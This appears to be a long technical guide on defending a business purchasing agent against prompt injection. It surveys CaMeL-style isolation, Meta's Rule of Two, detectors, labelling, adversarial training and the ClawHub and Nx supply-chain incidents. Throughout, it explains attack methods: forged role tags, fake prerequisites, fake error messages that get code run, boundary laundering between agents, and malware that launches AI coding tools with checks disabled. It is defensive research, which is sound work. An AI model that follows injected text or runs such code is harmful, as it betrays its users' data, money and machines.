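The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, chat and travel, with 35 attacker goals. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

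The loss of usefulness grows once the policies are strict enough to matter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks. A completion rate therefore means little without a description of the policies in force. Someone also has to write and update those policies, and Willison worries that most users would do this badly.

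Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the company's maximum price is below €10. If the maximum is €10 or more, the program skips the change and CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, although its value now reveals that the maximum is at least €10. A later message to the supplier could depend on the flag and leak this information. CaMeL can also leak information when it retries failed programs, since each blocked attempt can disclose a little more.

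Their replacement labels every value at every step, and they proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that its tracking is sound. An agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The proof covers only the tracking, so an operator can still choose a bad policy.

Other successors extend the approach to new kinds of agent:

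- *SPA* (2026) is for agents that keep working across many requests. Its reader has no tools and no memory of the plan, and must answer in a format that the planner sets for each step.
- *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. The planner writes the whole plan, including its branches, before any model looks at the screen, and the run stops if a check finds signs of an attack.
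- CaMeLoT adds checks that examine a plan before it runs.
- Progent, an earlier system, leaves the agent as it is and applies rules to each tool call, so an operator can add it without rebuilding anything.

A serious weakness of most of these results is that they come from fixed sets of attacks. Filters and specially trained models also did well on such tests, but attackers who knew how the defences worked later beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* therefore tried an attack designed to get past Progent, on a small open model. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one hand-written attack on one weak model.

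### When protected agents pass work to each other

Protecting each agent separately leaves a gap between them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

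The first two agents behaved correctly because the planted text never reached their planners. The coordinator placed the summary inside its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the entire request as its user's orders and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

Multi-CaMeL splits each request into two parts. The first contains instructions, and the software keeps out anything derived from a tool's output. The second contains data, which the receiving planner can pass along but can't read. In tests on five models, with 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Older models account for most of the 12.9%. Without protection, GPT-4.1 failed in 36.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, though stronger attacks might well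 have succeeded against it.

The protection may not justify the drop in completed tasks. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one for the strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned figures from another period, and the agent above it carried on without detecting the error.

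Multi-CaMeL assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes orders from one other agent. A supplier's agent is outside that hierarchy, so everything it sends should be treated as data, not instructions. The finance agent should treat the purchasing agent's summaries the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against carrying an agent's earlier conversations into a new request, because those conversations may contain outside text.

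### Meta's Rule of Two

Many operators will not rebuild an agent around a new interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until models can reliably recognise and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
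- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property is wider, because it includes deleting a file or placing an order as well as sending data out. If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check must approve what the agent does. In Meta's example, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it asks before every booking or payment. It also opens only web addresses from trusted sources, because an address it composed itself could carry private data out.

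The purchasing agent has all three properties, so it needs to be split into two sessions. One could read suppliers' messages and answer their questions, with no access to the company's maximum prices. The other could see those prices and place orders, but would receive only numbers and part codes from the first. The split fails if both sessions load the same memory file, because text saved by the first session then reaches the second.

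The rule also does little to stop an infection from spreading. An agent with no private data can read strangers' text and send messages without breaking the rule, and a self-replicating prompt needs only those two abilities. Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst consequences of an injection, and lists spam and users confirming actions without checking them among the remaining problems.

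### The controls applied to the purchasing agent

The table shows how each control affects each of the five stages of an infection. The entries assume that the controls are set up correctly. They are inferred from how the controls work, because no experiment has tested the controls together on an agent like this one.

| Control | Stage it blocks | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
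| Messages from approved suppliers only | Entry, from strangers | Text from an approved supplier whose agent is compromised | New suppliers wait for a person |
| Disposable container | Persistence in its files, and payloads that damage the machine | Anything the agent sends during the session | Lasting notes need another home |
| List of permitted addresses | Payload and transmission to other addresses | Leaks to suppliers the agent may write to | Delay for each new address |
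| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Payloads outside the current task | Misuse of the task itself | Engineering work, interrupted jobs |
| Read-only instruction files | Persistence in those files | Text in memory and ordinary files | An administrator makes each change |
| Separate memory for each supplier | Persistence from one supplier to another | Reinfection when the same supplier returns | Less learning across suppliers |
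| Quarantined reader and planner | Adoption by the planner | False prices and dates | Fewer finished tasks, nearly three times the tokens |
| Fixed-format summaries | Transmission of text through the shared folder | Wrong figures | The finance agent loses explanations |
| Human approval | Payload and transmission, for the actions it covers | Whatever the reviewer misses | Staff time and delay |

Only the first control stops hostile text from arriving, and an agent whose job is to find new suppliers can't use it. Read-only instruction files, spending caps and fixed-format summaries are probably the best controls to start with, because they take little effort and the agent can still do its job. The quarantined reader adds the most protection where the agent negotiates with unknown suppliers. For routine reorders from known suppliers, a fixed list of actions would be enough.

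GitHub has deployed a similar combination for agents that work on software projects. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design based on the assumption that agents should not be trusted with secrets. The agent runs in a sandbox with read-only tools and a restricted network, and writes its proposed changes to a holding area. Software then removes secrets and checks for threats, and a separate job with narrow permissions applies the changes that pass. The purchasing agent could hand over its draft orders in the same way, so that the program that can spend money never reads a supplier's message.

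### Configuration faults to look for

Isolation often fails because someone has left a permitted path open, most commonly a shared folder. A purchasing agent may run in a well-built container, but if it can write to a folder that the finance agent reads, hostile text can get out in an ordinary file. An auditor should list every folder, log, calendar and ticket queue that two or more agents can reach, and check which agents write to each and whether free text is necessary there.

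It can be hard to see how much access an agent has, because it can act through other agents. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, an infected agent with few permissions sent a message to an agent that could run commands and use the network, and the second agent used those permissions to do what the attacker wanted. An agent's access therefore includes that of every agent that acts on its messages. Disabling both messaging and file writing stopped the worm in that study, but it also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

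Permissions also grow over time. OpenAI notes that an update can let a read-only connector write or reach a new destination. An operator can find permissions to remove by comparing what each credential allows with what the agent used over the past month. Two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together, as when one agent can read confidential prices and send external messages.

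Labels can be wrong from the start. Most systems that track data treat whatever the user types as trusted, so a buyer who pastes a supplier's email into a request gives that email the buyer's authority. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* adds that FIDES, another system of this kind, treats data with a missing label as trusted. An auditor should check what happens to unlabelled data and make "untrusted" the default.

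An operator can spot approvals given out of habit by checking the log. If one person approves hundreds of requests a week, refuses none and spends two seconds on each, the approval step no longer works as a control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even an attentive reviewer can miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on screen, so the software should remove such characters before showing a draft. An operator can test whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they ought to refuse, such as an order for a part that the company doesn't use.

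## Checking messages and documents before the agent acts on them

Before a purchasing agent acts on a supplier's message, software can convert it to plain text, test whether it fits an expected format, label its source and run a detector over it. If a malicious message gets through, whether it does harm depends on how well the developer has trained the model to resist it. The conversion and the format test should come first because they are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules however persuasive the message is, whereas the detector and the model judge language and can be fooled by well-chosen wording.

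### Converting to plain text

Anyone reviewing the agent's work should be able to see everything the model reads. Office files make this difficult because they can contain text in hidden rows, comments, image descriptions, white lettering and characters that take up no space on screen. A conversion program can extract all the text in a file, then draw each page as an image, read the image with character recognition and compare the two versions. Any text that appears only in the extracted version was invisible to a person. In a price list, the program can delete the hidden text and keep a copy, but it should hold the file for a person to review if that text contains whole sentences.

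The program should also remove text that imitates the agent's own control markers, such as forged role tags and tool commands. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks against two undefended models that the attackers had not targeted, and forged conversation turns and tool commands accounted for 90–97% of the successes. Removing the markers does not stop text that imitates a trusted role through its style.

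Conversion also does nothing about hostile text in plain view. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's attacking model, when given an image generator, produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a false web address on it. A person and the model reading it would see the same receipt, so the comparison would not reveal a problem.

### Accepting only a fixed format

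A price list needs very few words. The company could accept only these fields:

| Field | What the program accepts |
|---|---|
| Part number | A number already in the company's catalogue |
| Unit price | A number within 30% of the last price paid |
| Currency | One of three codes |
| Minimum quantity | A whole number up to 10,000 |
| Delivery time | A whole number of days up to 180 |

A conventional program reads the fields and rejects everything else, including extra columns. It takes the description of each part from the company's own catalogue, so the supplier can't insert free text. It sends any price outside the range to a buyer.

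A single free-text field undoes much of this. OpenAI sometimes required GPT-Red's attacks to match the format of a tool's normal reply. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the attack sits in the description field of an otherwise ordinary cryptocurrency record. GPT-5.4 followed it and passed on advice to switch off a login protection, but GPT-5.6 ignored it.

No format can prevent a supplier from entering a false number. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in specification documents that models used to write compliance records. With Claude Sonnet 5, attempts to override the model's instructions never worked, and attempts to break the output format worked 1% of the time. Across all the attack types, injections still succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, because the model was much worse at resisting falsified facts. The average for GPT-4o, a far older model, was 55.8%.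 A false delivery time of 12 days is still a valid entry, so the company can catch it only by comparing it with something the supplier doesn't control, such as the company's own record of past deliveries.

### Labelling where text came from

Messages that have to contain free text need a record of where the content came from and what has handled it. Software can act on that record, as CaMeL does when it blocks a tool call. Many systems instead show the record to the model as a label and tell it to treat the labelled text as data. Microsoft calls its version of this spotlighting and, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, combines several defences.

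Labels shown to a model work well against attacks whose writers did not expect them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AgentDojo benchmark's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting. When the researchers searched for attacks that would get past the labels, the rate rose above 95%. "Prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the outside text, had the same result. One successful attack presented the harmful steps as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's job, so reminding the model of the job did not help.

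Labels are also weak against an attack that alters how the agent does its task without giving it a new one. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested such attacks on several models:

| Model | Attack success without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% |

This is probably because the planted text looks like information relevant to the task, and a model can rely on false information even when it correctly treats it as data. All four models completed slightly more clean tasks with the labels than without them, so there is little reason to leave the labels out.

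The company's own software has to write the label that identifies a message's sender. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an agent that ran a vending machine in its office, and GPT-Red faked metadata that named a trusted administrator as the sender. The vending agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. The purchasing agent's mail gateway should therefore take the sender's identity from the account that delivered the message and discard any claim inside the text. When the purchasing agent summarises a supplier's email, the summary should also carry the supplier's label, because otherwise the finance agent will read the supplier's words as a colleague's.

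### Running a detector

A detector is usually a small language model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each document before the agent sees it, and the software withholds any document that scores above a threshold. Detectors are among the easiest defences to adopt because they require no change to the agent.

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested twelve published defences, four of them detectors. The original papers for most of the twelve had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers ran a loop in which a model proposed an attack, tested it against the defence, and revised it according to the score. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against three of the detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor), and 71% succeeded against the fourth, PIGuard. The researchers also held a contest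 with over 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a subset where the automated search broke 69%.

Many of the winning texts read like dull company policy. One required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain tracking file. To recognise this as an attack, a detector would need information showing that the company has no such rule. Lowering the detection threshold would catch more of these texts but also flag more genuine messages, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

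The search used the detector's confidence score, which a supplier's agent would not see, but anyone can download most of these detectors and practise on them. A more important limit is that the researchers tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure how much effort each failure took. Their figures therefore don't predict how a detector will perform against someone who sends the same crude injection to a thousand companies. The researchers consider detectors limited but still useful, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

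Other detectors watch what the agent does. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text rather than the user's request. MELON failed against 76% of attacks from a search run without any knowledge of it. When the search was run with full knowledge of the method, it found text that had no harmful effect while the agent was only summarising, and the attacks' success rate rose to 95%.

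Operators also have to decide what happens to a flagged document. PromptGuard discards it, along with whatever the agent needed from it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which an agent protected this way finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack. An attacker who can't control the purchasing agent could still stop it from buying anything. Operators can limit that damage by holding the flagged message for a person to review while the agent continues with the other suppliers.

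### Training the model to resist

Developers use adversarial training to make a model follow the ranking of roles (the instruction hierarchy) more reliably. They attack the model during training and reward it when it resists.

Human testers can't write enough attacks for this, and models soon learn the specific ones they see. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red by self-play. In each round, GPT-Red edits one piece of outside content, such as an email body, and can test drafts on the defending model before submitting a final version. GPT-Red is rewarded if that version succeeds. The defending model is rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, because a model rewarded only for resisting could learn to refuse everything. In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red ended up using a narrow set of attacks. Training it against many defenders made it look for each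 one's weakness.

The most effective attack GPT-Red found was text that resembled the target's private reasoning, which the target then continued as if it were its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a hard set of these attacks. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

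The number of attacks in a training set is a poor guide to its value. In research described by Help Net Security, two tools attacked the same small model, which the researchers then retrained separately on each tool's attacks. One tool had produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger set did worse. At its worst it failed on 19 of 40 hard tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The tools tended to find one trick and reword it, so the larger set probably contained more versions of the same attacks rather than more kinds of attack. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. An operator who hears that a vendor tested its agent against thousands of attacks should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

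### How often attacks still succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that the security firm Gray Swan held with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In each of the 41 scenarios, the contestant controlled one part of an email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its reply.

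The share of contestants' attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini at least one succeeded in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used business tools (4.8%), the setting closest to the purchasing agent, and least often against coding agents (2.5%).

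When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the others 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests its own agent should therefore use attacks that have worked on strong models, because resisting weaker attacks is little evidence that the agent is secure. One attack template, based on the claim that the model was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

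The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack, and a supplier normally couldn't. But each attack was a single piece of text, whereas a supplier's agent can read the reply and try again with a more convincing story.

OpenAI later ran GPT-Red on scenarios from the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human contestants. GPT-5.5, which had not practised against the target, did about as well as the humans, so much of the gap comes from practice. GPT-5.6 withstood all the old human attacks when OpenAI replayed them, but some of GPT-Red's new attacks succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a success rate of about 3.8% for the stronger injections on GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate may be lower in a finished product, because OpenAI tested the model without the surrounding safeguards.

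Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and newer models resist attacks much better. The next table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds. Figures marked A come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes. Figures marked G come from Gray Swan's more recent public tracker, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The two sets of attacks may differ, so small differences between A and G figures mean little.

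| Model | Compromised within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | A |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | G |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | G |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | A |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | A |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | A |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | G |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | G |

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in the company's own tests (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Choosing a resistant model is one of the most effective decisions an operator can make, but a newer model isn't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 8.4% on the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

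A model's rate also depends on which attacks the testers count. For Opus 4.5, it is 0.5% for everything the contestants tried, 2.5% for attacks that had already beaten at least one model, and 4.7% for a set Gray Swan considered very strong.

### What repetition does

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is $1 - (1-p)^{n}$, the same formula as for mutations among agents. At 3.8% per attempt, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts.

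Measured results are lower than this formula predicts, sometimes much lower. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the next two from the figures that Schneier on Security quotes, and the last from VentureBeat.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
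| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The main reason is that an average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to injection and the other half fail 7.6% of the time. The average is still 3.8%, but the chance that at least one of 18 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is only 38%, and more attempts can never raise that chance above 50%. Real tasks vary at least this much. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one small model faced 21 scenarios 50 times each. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never in three. Attempts also resemble one another, so if a trick has failed ten times, an eleventh wording will probably fail too.

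Attackers benefit from learning which attempts work. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) studied groups of attacking agents that shared a leaderboard. The strongest attacking model consulted the leaderboard more often, switched sooner to whatever was working and was better at rewording an injection so that it did not look suspicious. A text that has worked once is much more likely to succeed than an average attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. An attacker can therefore experiment on a copy of the purchasing agent's model elsewhere, then send the company one message that is likely to succeed.

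Counting suspicious messages helps against an attacker who has to learn by trial and error on the company's own agent. If the company stops dealing with a supplier after three suspicious messages, the independent estimate falls from 50% to 11%. The count should run across all of a supplier's conversations.

### Several weak checks together

Filters can still be useful despite the results of *The Attacker Moves Second*. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says that injection, like scams, will probably never be fully solved, but that layers of defence can make attacks increasingly difficult. The same text has to get past every layer, and each failed attempt leaves a record.

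There is some evidence that safeguards help. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. For its successor, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. The benefit was much smaller for Opus 4.6 operating a screen, where safeguards lowered the success rate over 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

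Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers underestimates how many attacks get through. If a detector misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 3.8%, the two together would let through 0.38% only if their failures were independent. A request disguised as company policy can get past both for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors. Layers are still worth having against ordinary attackers, who try many targets and spend little effort on each, but they don't justify giving the agent more permissions.

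### Warnings, planted memories and cooperation

Operators often try to make an agent more suspicious with a written warning or examples of good conduct. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects teamwork. They simulated agents working towards a shared goal while an attacker controlled one of them and used it to corrupt the rest. They tested two versions of a general safety instruction and two "vaccines", which were false memories of safely handling a malicious message, planted in each agent.

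Both approaches reduced the spread of malicious instructions and the number that agents carried out. They also tended to make the agents worse at collaborating, which is the "tax" of the title. The agents ran on GPT models that are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today. Some tradeoff is likely to remain, because an unusual request from a colleague can look much like an attack. A false memory could also mislead anyone who later uses the agent's memory as evidence of what happened.

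A warning may also add little protection if the model is already resistant. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in 24 browser trials under four system prompts. One prompt warned that all page content was untrusted, and another told the model to follow any instructions it saw on the page. Twenty-four trials can't rule out a modest difference between the prompts, but they suggest that most of the protection came from training. This is consistent with the success of the short warning in *Mind Viruses*, which was tested on a more susceptible model and aimed at one kind of request.

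Before adding a warning, an operator can test whether it makes the agent refuse harmless requests. The test set should include unusual ones, such as a supplier asking to split a delivery because a road has closed. If the agent starts to refuse these, the company will lose business because the agent is too suspicious.

### Checking the supplier's message and price list

The two items in the purchasing example need different treatment. This arrangement is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

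| Check | Price list | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Extract the cells, delete hidden rows and comments | Remove invisible characters and forged tags |
| Fixed format | Accept the five fields only | Use a form for quotes and delays, and allow free text only for negotiation |
| Source label | The gateway attaches the supplier's account | The same, and every summary inherits it |
| Detector | Not needed for the accepted numbers | Hold a flagged message for a person and count it against the supplier |
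| Model's resistance | The model sees only the five fields | The model reads what remains, so choose a resistant one |

The price list is the easier of the two. Once the program has reduced it to five fields, a hidden instruction cannot reach the model, but the list could still contain a false price or delivery time.

The message is harder to check because negotiation requires free text. OpenAI advises giving an agent a specific job instead of telling it to review emails and do whatever is needed. The purchasing agent might be told to "find the price and delivery date offered for part 4471" rather than "deal with this email". This leaves less room for the supplier's text to influence what the agent does next.

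Some messages will pass every check on arrival. Suppose the supplier's agent asks the purchasing agent to quote the supplier's terms in full in any summary, for the warehouse's benefit. The request is visible, comes from the right account and contains nothing a detector would recognise, so a model that tends to follow requests will probably comply. Comparing the agent's output with the message it has just read, as Morris II's detector does, could still catch the copied passage before it reaches the shared folder.

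## Checking code, packages and skills from another system

The model behind the purchasing agent can prevent harm from the supplier's connector script only before running it. After that, the script runs with whatever access the agent's account has, regardless of the model's training against injection.

A skill can do harm both as code and as text that persuades a model. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses a skill. The agent reads a short description of the skill at the start of a session and, when a user's request matches it, loads the skill's instructions into its context. It runs the skill's scripts when the instructions call for them. An attacker can put the harmful part in the scripts or the instructions, or split it between them. For example, the instructions might have the agent download a settings file that a script later loads. A reviewer who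 checks only the script or only the instructions may then find nothing wrong. Skills were also the most successful of the three routes in *AgentWorm*.

### Text that gets code executed

An attacker can also use text to get code executed, even when the user only asked to read a file. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this on systems in which one model, the orchestrator, assigns work to agents that read files, browse the web or run code. The user asks for the contents of a file, which contains a fake error message claiming that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tries to get round it by telling the code-running agent to execute the file, which gives the attacker control of the machine.

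The researchers tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with four models from 2024, running ten trials for each combination of settings. In the main test, a web page led the system to download the malicious file. Averaged across models, the system ran the file in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it was organised. GPT-4o-mini ran it every time in one AutoGen set-up. When a single web page contained both the error message and the code, the averages fell to about 20%. Three older prompt injections almost never worked.

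GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but it ran it in 58% to 90% of the web trials. Testing how one model responds to a harmful request is therefore weak evidence about a system built from it. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a warning not to execute it. The code-running agent then executed it. Triedman and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because it works through error reports passed between agents, but in both a model acts on an outsider's text.

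Later work has tested the same weakness in other forms, without repeating the original experiment on current models:

- Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) released a set of working demonstrations.
- Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, used web pages to make agents hand a task back and forth without end. The attack did nothing to single agents but succeeded 80% of the time, on average, against teams running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it.
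- *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) planted false information in files that coding agents searched. With one kind of false correction, Claude Opus 5 went wrong in 31 of 180 trials when it read the files itself, and in 128 of 180 when it relied on reports from weaker Haiku 4.5 agents.
- In the six-agent system of *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacks through outside content, such as documents and replies from other companies' software, succeeded 43% of the time, more than any other kind.

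The last three did not measure whether malicious code ran, so they support the general point about relayed information but don't change the 45–64% figure. Checking the messages between agents only partly helps. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* describes attacks that got past checkers built on advanced models, and proposes enforcing rules about how control may pass between agents. For the purchasing agent, one such rule would be that nothing a supplier sends can lead to a call to the tool that runs scripts.

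### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers reached OpenClaw's users through its public skill marketplace, ClawHub, within weeks of the marketplace's opening. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, the first malicious skill appeared on January 27, 2026, and seven accounts uploaded 386 more on January 31.

Reports of the campaign give very different totals. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and counted 341 (12%) as malicious. Antiy counted 1,184. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76, and *ClawdPwned* identified 49 as likely malicious.

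| Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first report | Skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit | 341 |
| Koi, February 16 | All its findings so far, after ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills | 824 |
| Antiy, February 5 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Snyk | Skills confirmed by hand, with all versions of a skill counted once | 76 |
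| *ClawdPwned* | Likely malicious skills among 2,556 | 49 |

The figures of 341 and 1,184 are compatible. Koi counted the malicious skills on the marketplace at one moment, while Antiy, a few days later, counted all that had ever been there. Totals could also change quickly. VirusTotal (2026) had found 314 malicious skills from the most active account and expected more, and Antiy later attributed 677 packages to it. Antiy's total may also include several packages of the same skill. Dividing 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up would be wrong, because most of the malicious ones had been removed.

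Malicious skills are much rarer across the wider market. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills (about 0.2%), and *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 among 150,000 (about 0.3%), though scans miss some malicious skills.

In most of the attacks, the "Prerequisites" section of the skill's documentation falsely listed a helper program as required. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not look inside. On a Mac, the reader had to paste a command into the terminal, and the command fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Guo and colleagues found a fake prerequisite in 86% of the 703 malicious skills they collected. The trick works on people as well as agents, because AI tools often do need extra software.

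A few skills were more subtle. Koi found two working search tools for a betting market with a backdoor among hundreds of lines of ordinary code. The backdoor opened only when someone ran a search, so checking the installation steps would not have revealed it. Twelve of the 703 skills attacked the agent's instructions or goals instead of the computer. One rewrote the agent's statement of purpose and told it to spread a "Project Exodus" to other agents, but Guo and colleagues report no case of it spreading.

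ClawHub then began scanning skills. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills that the scans had not blocked. One had 22 megabytes of filler in its documentation, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Another gave financial advice and fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice after the skill had been reviewed. In June, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity service reported a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that led developers and agents to run malicious installation steps.

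### The 2025 attacks on npm

Skills are new, but programmers have long built software from other people's packages. Many JavaScript projects download theirs from npm, a public registry, and a package can run a script as soon as it is installed. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Nx was downloaded 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). According to Hive Pro, the attackers had used a flaw in the project's automated workflow to steal its publishing token, so the malicious versions came from the genuine account.

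JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) explains that the malware started from the installation script. It then looked for AI coding tools (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) on the victim's machine, started them with their permission checks switched off, and prompted them to find files worth stealing. The malware did not need to persuade a model to start, but it did need one for this search. Deepwatch notes that some of the tools refused. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) cites the security firm Wiz's estimates that about half the compromised machines had such a tool, and that fewer than a quarter of the attempts to steal data through one succeeded.

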